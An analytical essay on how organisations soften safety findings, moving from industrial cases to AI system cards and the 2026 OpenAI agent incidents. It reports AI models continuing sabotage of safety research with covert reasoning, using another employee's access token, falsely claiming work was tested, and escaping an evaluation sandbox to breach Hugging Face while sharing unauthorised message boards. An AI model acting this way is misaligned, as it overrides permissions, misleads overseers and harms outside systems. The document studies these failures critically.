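The plant's safety manager gave two reasons for not reporting the incidents. The first was that reporting such events to outsiders was not part of the company's culture. The group's standards required only internal reports, and the plant generally obeyed state rules that matched those standards and negotiated or broke the others. The second was that an inspector had suspended production at a sister plant after it reported an incident. But Etienne found that the suspension came after the two incidents, so it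 cannot explain why the managers kept quiet. He suggests that they also wanted to protect the plant's reputation, and that some staff saw the incidents as proof that the safeguards worked. Fear of a penalty for not reporting seems to have had almost no influence. The minimum fine was €1,500, and a court had fined a Total refinery €2,000 for failing to report an oil spill.

The inspectors made it easy for the plant to stay silent. They had issued it no formal notice in 15 years, and when it exceeded its air pollution limits they only made recommendations. The plant's safety representatives regularly invited the inspectors to meetings, but they did not come. They could also have read the internal register. One inspector praised the plant's transparency, which included volunteering reports of minor problems. Etienne concludes that a company may build trust by admitting small problems and then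 hide larger ones to protect that trust. After a nearly identical incident later, an operator told the inspector. The safety manager argued that the plant had contained everything, mentioned the sister plant's shutdown, and avoided a penalty.

This study covered a single plant, and the researchers arrived months after the events. Etienne also surveyed France's 240 most hazardous chemical plants in 2008, and about a third replied. Of those, 8% said they would report an incident immediately, 87% would first assess it internally and then decide, and 5% would not report it. Assessing an incident internally is reasonable, but it leaves the decision to people who have a reason to find it minor. Of the 135 chemical-industry events in the national database for 2006, 108 had very probably been visible to outsiders or had killed someone. Companies may mainly report what others would discover anyway,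 although visible events are also more likely to be serious.

The managers who make these assessments may be reading softened accounts. In *Risky Information* (1998), Mascini analysed 208 internal reports of accidents and near-accidents that employees of a large factory wrote between 1990 and 1995. He chose reports in which the writer blamed or excused somebody, and scored the harshness of each judgement based on the strength of the accusation, the description of the consequences, the cause and the proposed remedy. Employees were most lenient towards people in their own unit and harshest towards people from outside their department. They were also more lenient when the event had caused damage, when blame could harm a colleague most.

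People also seemed to avoid judging close colleagues when they could. Someone has to explain an accident that caused damage, but no one has to comment on a near-accident. Near-accidents made up 39% of the judgements about people in the writer's own unit, compared with 86% of those about people outside the department. One employee who blamed another shift's "negligence/laziness" for a lack of gloves became less popular when that shift found out who had written the report.

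Mascini had no independent account of each event. Close colleagues may have been lenient because they understood the circumstances better, and outsiders may have been too harsh. But a manager who doesn't know how well a report's writer knows the person at fault cannot correct for leniency or harshness.

### Why silence does not give companies away

Economists have argued that a regulator should be able to learn the truth even from companies that say nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose three firms make safety valves, with yearly failure risks of 1% for firm A, 6% for B and 8% for C. Each firm can prove its figure at no cost. The agency knows the three figures but not which belongs to whom, and every firm wants to look as safe as possible.

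| Firms still silent | Risk the agency assumes for each | Firm that gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5%, the average of all three | A, because its risk is 1% |
| B and C | 7%, the average of the two | B, because its risk is 6% |
| C | 8% | None |

B would at first rather stay silent, since 5% makes it look better than it is. Once A has disclosed its figure, B has to disclose too, and the agency can then work out C's figure even if C discloses nothing. On this argument, voluntary disclosure would be enough, and the French inspectorate would hardly need a law.

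The argument requires the agency to know that the company has something to disclose. The French inspectors did not know that the stirring device had failed, so to them the managers' silence looked like an uneventful year. The FAA's training group likewise did not know there was anything to disclose about low-speed MCAS, so it could not find Boeing's silence suspicious. In a hypothetical industry of 600 valve makers, 200 have a risk of 1%, 200 a risk of 6% and 200 a risk of 8%, and half the firms at each level have tested their valves. The 100 tested firms at 1% disclose their risk. The 500 silent firms are 300 untested firms with an average risk of 5%, 100 tested firms at 6% and 100 at 8%, so the agency assumes a risk of 5.8% for each. The tested firms at 6% therefore do better by staying silent, and both they and the tested firms at 8% can pass for untested firms.

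Disclosure also has to do the firm little harm. If disclosing hurt each of the three firms as much as looking two percentage points riskier, A would still disclose, because its apparent risk would fall from 5% to 1%. B would gain only one point, from 7% to 6%, so it would stay silent, and C could then stay silent without revealing that it is the riskiest. In safety reporting, the harm may be a halt in production. One manager who answered Etienne's survey wrote that he would "never again" report an incident, and that his main concern was the cost of a suspension.

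The third requirement, that the agency can verify what firms tell it, is hard to meet when failures are rare. If all three firms claim a risk of 1%, the agency would need about 300 failure-free test runs from each to support the claim with 95% confidence. The difficulty of proving a danger also affects whether inspectors pursue it. Mascini cites research by Keith Hawkins on English labour inspectors, who took far more companies to court over obvious accidents than over long-term health risks, which they considered graver but found harder to prove.

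People report more when an outsider can check. Mascini also describes Michal Tamuz's 1987 study of airline pilots, who reported significantly more near-accidents after airlines installed computers that recorded deviations during flight. Under the rules, pilots who reported an incident could not be held responsible for it, so staying silent had become riskier than reporting. The gap between the number of reports on deviations the computers recorded and the number on those they missed also grew, which suggests that pilots were still leaving out some incidents only they knew about.

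### When the agency does the reassuring

Even an agency that has bad news may not pass it on. In the 1980s, a fatal brain disease called BSE, or "mad cow disease", spread among British cattle through feed made from animal remains. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that the disease had probably infected people too. By the time Lord Phillips, a judge, reported on the affair in October 2000, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying of the human form.

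Officials had hoped that BSE would behave like scrapie, a sheep disease that is not known to infect people. In February 1989, a working party of experts under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Phillips found that people lost sight of this warning and went on citing the report as if it had proved scientifically that the risk was remote. This fits March and Simon's concept of uncertainty absorption well, because people repeated the conclusion for years without the doubt.

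By September 1994, new research had significantly changed the scientific view of the risk, according to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*. The government kept repeating that beef was safe to eat, sometimes without qualification. One witness described this as "leaning into the wind" to balance alarming news coverage.

The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (Phillips et al., 2000) concluded that the government did not lie, since it believed the risk was remote. It also concluded that the government was preoccupied with preventing "an alarmist over-reaction" and that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake. The government did not hide the new findings about the disease, but it never told the public that infection now seemed more likely. That was withholding in the sense used here. Even a minister who sincerely thought beef was safe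 should have told people that scientists had become less sure.

The secrecy also weakened the government's own precautions. Officials did not tell the people who had to apply and enforce the safety rules that lives might depend on those rules, and an inspector who thinks a rule is a formality has less reason to insist on it.

In *'Too secret...too late'*, Southwood blamed the agriculture ministry for being too soft on industry and for an "over-optimistic interpretation of scientific advice". A chapter published by the European Environment Agency attributes the failure to the ministry's duty to promote the interests of farmers and the food industry as well as protect consumers. The inquiry found that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers over consumers. The chapter and the inquiry may both be right, because officials with two duties can favour one without a policy of doing so.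 The inquiry also found that expert advisory committees had repeatedly watered down their risk assessments to avoid alarming the public, according to the Independent's *Public misled over BSE*.

The officials had reason to fear over-reaction, since a scare could ruin thousands of farmers. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain, though in 2000 some epidemiologists could not rule out more than 100,000 deaths. But nobody could have known in 1995 that the toll would be so low, and the evidence then did not justify unqualified assurances.

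In Japan, a regulator asked the nuclear industry to justify the regulator's own reassuring claim. The Nuclear Safety Commission had told operators that they need not plan for a lasting loss of all power because it was so unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification. The Fukushima accident began with such a loss of power. In 2012, a parliamentary commission reported that the accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The main nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. What the parliamentary commission called collusion may partly have been shared optimism, but the Nuclear Safety Commission was not checking the claim when it asked operators to support a conclusion it had already reached.

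Officials can also produce false reassurance without help from industry. In *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne describes what happened to sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain left radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on their hills. The government at first dismissed any risk. In June 1986 it banned the farmers from moving or slaughtering their sheep, but said the ban would last only three weeks. Its scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium, as clay does. But the hill soil is peaty, and the caesium kept passing into the grass and the sheep. The ban became indefinite, and the government did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

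The farmers knew their land and animals better than the scientists did. When the scientists fenced in sheep to test whether a clay mineral would reduce contamination, farmers warned that hill sheep would not thrive in enclosures, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason. Wynne's evidence comes largely from interviews with the farmers, so it shows their reactions to the official advice more reliably than officials' private views. Many farmers said they would have trusted the scientists more if the scientists had admitted they were unsure. The three-week forecast lacked the caveat that it applied only to clay soils because the scientists had overlooked this, not because a company or press officer had removed it.

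### Tests and plans that reassure without informing

A company may send the regulator every document it asks for and still tell it very little. Rae and Alexander describe how this happened with the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787, two of which failed in January 2013. In 2006, the battery manufacturer drove a steel nail through a cell and concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others. It documented only one such test, on a development model and below the battery's maximum operating temperature. The supplier of the power system containing the batteries used the manufacturer's figures in its risk analysis, Boeing used the supplier's analysis in its own, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's analysis.

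Boeing's safety assessment estimated that a 787 battery cell would vent smoke less than once in 10 billion flight hours. Two batteries failed within the first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of even one failure in that time would have been at most about 1 in 190,000. Later reviews made people more confident in the batteries but added hardly any evidence, because each reviewer took the previous approval as a sign that the batteries were safe.

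The manufacturer also scanned every battery for defects, but at a resolution too low to show them. Suppose one battery in ten is defective and the scan passes 99% of both sound and defective batteries. A battery that passes still has a 10% chance of being defective. If the scan instead caught 80% of defective batteries and still passed 99% of sound ones, that chance would fall to about 2%. The regulator would read "passed inspection" in both cases, so it needs to know how often the inspection misses a defect.

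Government departments can mislead themselves in the same way. In 2009, the Australian government began paying to insulate homes, and industry representatives told officials that people had died installing foil insulation in New Zealand. Officials then held risk workshops, some with outside consultants, and produced a risk register that omitted training and workplace safety. The consultants later said they had only organised the process, while the officials said they had hired the consultants as experts. Four young installers died within months, two of them electrocuted while using metal staples with foil. In Rae and Alexander's account, the risk assessment led the department to overlook a danger it had already heard about.

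Plans for extreme events can be even less informative, because nobody can test them. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents". His examples include plans for evacuating people in a nuclear war and for cleaning up huge oil spills. The planners have little relevant experience, so they treat the disaster as a larger version of something familiar. For example, they plan for a wrecked tanker by adding more boats to a method that works on a small spill in calm water. Clarke argued that such plans mainly serve to persuade outsiders that the organisation has the danger under control. BP's response plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which the American regulator approved before the Deepwater Horizon spill, listed walruses among the local wildlife. No walruses live in the Gulf, so probably nobody at BP or the agency had read the plan with a real spill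 in mind.

Defenders of plans and safety cases (documents in which a company argues that its system is safe enough) reply that writing them forces people to think. Rae and Alexander partly agree, because an engineer who tries to prove formally that a design meets its safety requirements may find an error in the design or an ambiguity in the requirements. The French chemical plant is evidence for both sides. Inspectors praised its safety cases as real studies rather than paperwork, and its catch tank and filter contained the runaway reactions. But none of those studies had led the engineers to the flaw that the two incidents exposed.

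The benefit of writing a safety case depends on whether the writers expect to find problems. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. He proposed the name "risk case" instead. Rae and Alexander think that renaming an established document would cause confusion, but agree that its stated purpose affects what people look for.

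A regulator could also ask what the company changed because of the analysis. If it changed nothing, the design may have been good, or the analysts may have missed its faults. The regulator could check by having someone plant a few known faults in the design documents and counting how many the analysts find, as software testers sometimes do with deliberate errors in code.

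## Are AI developers' published safety claims more reassuring than their evidence?

Before an AI developer releases a model, its staff and invited outside testers evaluate several versions, and specialists write up the results. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how those results affect the company's risk assessment. The company publishes a system card, which can run to more than 300 pages, and a launch post of a few pages for customers and journalists. Executives later repeat the main points in interviews and to legislators.

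Outsiders seldom see developers' internal write-ups, but a long system card contains results, a discussion of them, a list of key findings and an executive summary. Readers can compare each of the last three with the part it condenses, as Sumner and colleagues compared press releases with journal papers.

### One test result in five wordings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one model in two forms. Fable 5, released publicly on 9 June 2026, has filters that pass requests about risky subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of these filters, and only vetted partners can use it.

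Before Mythos 5's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had it act as a research assistant on AI safety projects. The model never sabotaged the research when it started a task from scratch. AISI then gave it transcripts in which it appeared to have already begun the sabotage. Mythos 5 actively continued in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. When Mythos 5 continued and the transcript included its reasoning, that reasoning did not match its output in 69% of cases, which AISI counted as covert behaviour.

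AISI cautioned that its results might overstate or understate the risk. A model may never meet such a transcript in real use, and the tests covered few scenarios. But a model could also start misbehaving because of a misunderstanding and then continue. The tested model's good behaviour on fresh tasks might not hold in real use, because when asked it could often tell the tests from real work.

| Text | Wording |
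|---|---|
| AISI's statement, in the card | 14%, against 2% and 1% for earlier models; "noteworthy", though it may not happen in real use |
| Anthropic's risk assessment, in the card | Higher rates than earlier models; not "actively dangerous", given the artificial set-up |
| Key findings, in the card | "Somewhat more vulnerable" to prefilling |
| Executive summary, in the card | No mention; behaviour "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" |
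| Launch post | No mention; misaligned behaviour "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8" |

The numbers were dropped at the first step, and the finding itself was dropped at the third. The executive summary kept other bad news, such as the model's occasional reckless or destructive actions and its apparent awareness that they were wrong. The alignment paragraph in Anthropic's launch post mentioned none of this.

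The sentence in the launch post is still accurate. It refers to an automated audit in which AI investigators tried to provoke bad behaviour in about 2,900 investigations per model. An average over many kinds of behaviour can stay level while one of them gets much worse. Anthropic also printed AISI's statement at length, and the launch post directs readers to the card. The omission looks more like a result of summarising than of withholding, although the post left out the least reassuring comparison with Opus 4.8, the model it used as its baseline.

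Another outside test lost its caveats sooner. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to judge whether the model could automate AI research. METR called the evaluation preliminary. The tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so METR relied partly on information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model was "likely unable" to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information.

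In the executive summary, Anthropic wrote only that METR's testing "was consistent with" its own conclusion that the model remained well below the level of the company's engineers. But a test that finds no upper limit on a model's abilities is also consistent with a more capable model. The check was also less independent than the sentence suggests, because part of the evidence came from Anthropic. The FAA's review of the Boeing 787's batteries had a similar weakness, because it relied on Boeing's analysis.

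Some caveats reached the launch post. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping develop new chemical or biological weapons, but wrote in the executive summary that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In one exercise on crop disease, two of three teams of general biologists using the model had outperformed all three teams that included specialists. In the launch post, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that its existing, narrow block on bioweapons questions was enough. It also disclosed that, in a brief test, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a general way round the safeguards. A public bounty scheme had found none in over 1,000 hours.

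These two caveats help explain why Fable 5 has such strict filters, which sometimes block harmless questions and annoy customers. The sabotage result doesn't explain anything a customer would notice, so someone writing a launch post might leave it out without meaning to hide it. However, one launch is too little evidence for a general rule about which caveats get left out.

Anthropic's headline claim about prompt injection is harder to defend. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. Anthropic called Fable 5 "our most robust generally-available model" against such attacks. In the executive summary, it cited a record result on an outside benchmark and scores between those of the model's two predecessors on coding and computer-use tests, but left out the browser test. With the safeguards then in use, browser attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 6.5%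 of attempts, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

The headline fits most of the tests run without safeguards, since the two models were then about equally easy to attack in a browser. But customers use the model with its safeguards. The browser figures are on page 97 of the card, where Anthropic also reported that updated safeguards, which it planned to introduce, had stopped every attack.

Summaries can also overstate risk. The executive summary of Anthropic's card at first rated alignment risk (the danger of serious harm from a model that acts against its developer's intentions) as "low", although the body of the card rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, after 16 days. The dated list of changes at the front of the card shows that the company was correcting a mistake, not changing its assessment.

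A similar list in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the company narrowed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to cover only "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that the change, which looks like a retreat, restored the commitment's original wording. Anyone can check this in the card for the previous model.

### Audits of many documents

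The best-known percentages on this subject come from a sample that did not include the leading laboratories' system cards. For *From Claims to Compliance*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Mahule found 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims scored worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

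The reported interval for the 38.1% runs from 33.5% to 42.8%, almost exactly what the standard 95% formula gives for 412 independent claims. But the claims came from 92 documents, an average of four to five each, and claims in the same document are probably similar. If the correlation between them were a moderate 0.3, the interval would widen to roughly 31–45%. The percentages also don't measure how many claims were too reassuring, because the study measured whether readers could verify a claim. An unsupported claim may be true, and a well-supported one may still have lost a caveat.

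Many model cards on Hugging Face contain caveats, but these are often too general to be much use to a regulator. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's 500 most downloaded models. About 75% had safety-specific fields. The safety sections frequently relied on disclaimers that apply to every language model, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests or the conditions in which the safeguards fail. More popular models were no better documented, so demand from users does not seem to produce better evidence.

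For AI agents, the evidence is often missing altogether. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* summarises the AI Agent Index, which covers what the developers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed by the end of 2025. The index's researchers used public information and correspondence with the developers to fill in 45 fields for each agent. They found no information for 15% of all fields, but for agents that operate a web browser, 64% of the safety-related fields were empty. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, and 25 had no published results from internal safety tests.

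Leon Staufer, who led the update, said that many developers report on the underlying model but not on the agent they build from it, although the agent's tools and memory also affect its behaviour. He called the imbalance between information on capabilities and on safety "a weaker form of safety washing". However, the index records what developers publish, and some may have run tests they did not publish.

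The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades whole companies. Seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. These three scored higher on information sharing, between B− and B+. The reviewers also found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial behaviour or positions on legislation.

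That finding is directly relevant to whether safety claims are too reassuring, but it is among the most subjective in the index. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. One of them, Mistral, objected that the method penalises developers who let customers adapt a model and add their own safety controls.

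*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents without testing the models. They wrote that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on private test methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. They also thought Anthropic had reported safety regressions quietly "beneath a reassuring headline". The researchers saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about comparisons between models and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

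The traced result supports the criticism of the headline, but Simula's summary also leaves out a caveat. It describes Mythos 5 as about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, without mentioning that this happened only when the model continued a prefilled transcript. Anthropic's summary of AISI's test doesn't mention the increase. The two summaries would therefore give readers very different ideas of the same experiment.

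### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework required special safeguards for models at that level, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Since January, California law had required large developers to follow their published frameworks.

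The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher that presents the Midas Project's case, says OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI said in the card that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability.

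OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the card to clarify the meaning. It also said that the model had completed the company's full testing process, that proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed this judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the rule did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

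Part of this dispute is about what the rule meant. When the shuttle programme stopped counting cracked turbine blades as failures, the engines' record improved without any change in the engines. If OpenAI adopted its reading of the framework only after the model had reached the high level, its record similarly improved because the definition of a breach changed. If an internal document from before the test already contains the words "in conjunction with", the company merely explained its rule badly. The public record does not show which is true. However, OpenAI published its interpretation when it released the model, which a company trying to conceal a breach probably would not have done.

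Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were unnecessary only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company said it had no definitive test for this, so it relied on proxies. A model that "did not demonstrate" an ability on a proxy test may still have it. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason to doubt that the newer model lacked long-range autonomy, but it isn't proof, because a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of the level of autonomy that would require the safeguards.

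Gallagher describes two similar disputes, in each of which the company decided whether its own rule applied. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026, Google upgraded the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked for new risk evaluations, Google first said that the existing ones applied. It later said that it had run additional evaluations, and that these confirmed the upgrade was safe.

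Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original framework. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force the company to slow down while competitors continued. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His account concerns one company, and he gave it to explain why Anthropic was dropping binding commitments, but he was also admitting that the safety ratings had become commercially awkward.

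### What OpenAI's board heard in 2023

An earlier dispute at OpenAI concerned what its directors had heard about safety reviews. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff then threatened to leave, and within days of his dismissal he returned. Most of the directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, alleged in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had several times given the board inaccurate information about its few formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey gives an example in her book *The Optimist* (2025). According to Hagey, Altman told directors in 2022 that an internal safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

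OpenAI's answer relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the company's summary, the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the dismissal, cited this conclusion in his reply to Toner and said he was disappointed that she kept raising the matter.

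The two accounts may both be right. The lawyers addressed why the board dismissed Altman, while Toner alleges that some of what he told the board was wrong. Directors could lose trust in an executive over an inaccurate statement about safety reviews without thinking that any product was dangerous. OpenAI published a summary of the lawyers' review rather than the evidence, so outsiders cannot check what the lawyers found about individual statements. If Hagey's account is correct, Toner checked the original records rather than relying on a summary, which is one of the defences Downs described.

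### Bad news that companies publish about themselves

Developers do not simply filter bad news out of their system cards. In the June card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5, while running a simulated retail business, called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then did it anyway. In an automated test, Mythos 5 found another employee's access token, noted that using it was ethically questionable, and used it. The company also admitted that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, that its written reasoning was harder to follow, and that a bug had affected all the company's past results on one evaluation.

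Developers have also given their models more alarming ratings over time. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, one step above the rating that had caused the dispute over Codex. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk" and reported no new concerning properties in Opus 5. In September, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" for Opus 5.5. Readers cannot tell how large an increase this is, because Anthropic has not published probabilities for these ratings. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers likewise urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

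Sceptics answer that frightening claims can serve as advertising. In 2021, the historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism of a technology that accepts and inflates its sellers' boasts. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain favourable regulation, a charge the company disputed.

Parts of the June launch post fit this view. Anthropic warned that models of this class presented "significant risks" and claimed that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". A customer who reads that a model could help attackers break into computer systems also learns that it is very good at computing. Anthropic also described a test on the protein shells of viruses as evidence of both promise for gene therapy and a danger to be controlled.

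The objection that these disclosures are marketing is stronger for some than for others. A warning that a model is dangerously capable may attract buyers, but few buyers will be attracted by an admission that an agent ignores instructions, makes up a checksum (a code for verifying a file) or resists hidden commands less well than the previous model. Such admissions about control are therefore better evidence of candour than warnings about capability. In June, Anthropic put the warnings about cybersecurity and biology in both the card and the launch post, but most of the admissions about control appeared only in the card. Marketing could explain why the launch post left most of them out, but not why Anthropic published them at all.

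Warning that a model is highly capable can also hurt the developer. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic temporarily shut down both forms of the model for all users. A high rating may also require costly safeguards under the company's own framework, as the Codex dispute shows. A developer may therefore want customers to think that its model is very powerful and regulators to think that it is just below the threshold. Anthropic's judgement that its model was below the threshold for biological weapons, but less clearly than before, would suit both purposes. It would also be the natural way to describe a model that really was close to the threshold, and Anthropic did add filters that the public could see.

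### What only the internal drafts would show

The published texts do not show whether or when AISI's result reached the people who wrote the launch post, or whether an earlier draft mentioned it. If the writers never received it, it was lost on the way to them. If someone cut it because it would worry customers, the omission was deliberate, even though the figure remained in the card. Dated drafts of the framework and the minutes of the Safety Advisory Group would settle the Codex dispute.

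Outsiders also cannot tell how many tests a developer ran but left out, or whether a rating changed during editing. A final rating of "very low" may have been "low" in a draft by the people who ran the tests.

To check this, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, access to many of its internal chat channels and asked it to compare them with a near-final draft of the card's alignment section. The model judged the draft fair and reported that it included every substantive concern the model had found internally. It also reported that staff had expected some of the regressions as likely results of decisions to improve the new model in other ways, and that the draft did not give the reasons for those decisions.

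Anthropic published this review and called it broadly reasonable, but thought its tone was slightly warmer than the model's list of possible concerns seemed to merit. It did not publish the list with the review, so this check gave readers only a summary that the company itself considered slightly too positive. The reviewer was also Anthropic's own model, following instructions Anthropic wrote.

Internal drafts would not reveal errors in the first record of a test, and AI models now produce some of those records. In the same card, Anthropic described cases where Claude reported a software release as healthy without checking enough, or claimed to have tested work end to end when it had not. Claude models also served as investigators and judges in much of the alignment assessment.

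Outside testers are a partial remedy, and AISI supplied the least reassuring figures in the traced claim. However, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern at the institute and in the British government. Without early access, AISI cannot repeat its sabotage test in time to include the result in the system card at launch.

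## How did accounts of the 2026 AI agent incidents change?

A developer decides what to put in a system card, but it has less control over accounts of an incident, because victims, outside researchers and journalists can publish their own. On 16 July 2026, the model-sharing website Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and had escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI ran it.

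The public account kept changing until late September. Two non-profits supplied much of the outside evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on records that OpenAI showed METR, and Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects traces that agents left on public websites.

| Date | What the public learned | Source | Is OpenAI shown to have known earlier? |
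|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | AI agents had breached Hugging Face | Hugging Face | No; it traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July |
| 21 July | The agents belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI, after comparing notes with Hugging Face | For one day |
| 5 August | Agents had shared an unauthorised message board since May and had also breached OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference | Yes; responders found an intrusion on 5 July |
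| 26 August | OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May and June | OpenAI's technical report | Yes |
| 26 August | About 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack | METR, from OpenAI's records | Not shown |
| 4 September | Agents had used a German wiki as a second message board | Outside researchers | Yes, for weeks, according to unnamed employees |
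| 9 September | Agents had reached at least 12 more websites | Outside researchers | Not shown |
| Mid-September | Six further incidents | OpenAI | Not shown |
| 23 September | Agents had probed public data services as early as March | Transluce | Not shown |
| 25 September | Agents had probed US government websites | Transluce and OpenAI | Not shown |

Most of these changes made the incidents look more serious. Investigators of any large break-in keep finding more, so this alone does not show that OpenAI held anything back. Judging that, as with Chernobyl and Cruise, requires knowing what people inside the company had written down by the day of each public statement.

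### OpenAI's first account

OpenAI (2026) published its first statement one day after linking the attack to its own agents, and called its findings preliminary. The title, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, presented OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as a joint project. By 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) opened more plainly, saying that its models had "compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems".

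In July, straight after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI's August technical report gives a different sequence. On 17 July, the company asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. The next day, responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and passed them on to Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack, and that it had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

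OpenAI had therefore discovered something internally, but according to the same report, the activity that triggered the alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The July statement credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems. A reader could still have concluded that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking another company, when OpenAI had first learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

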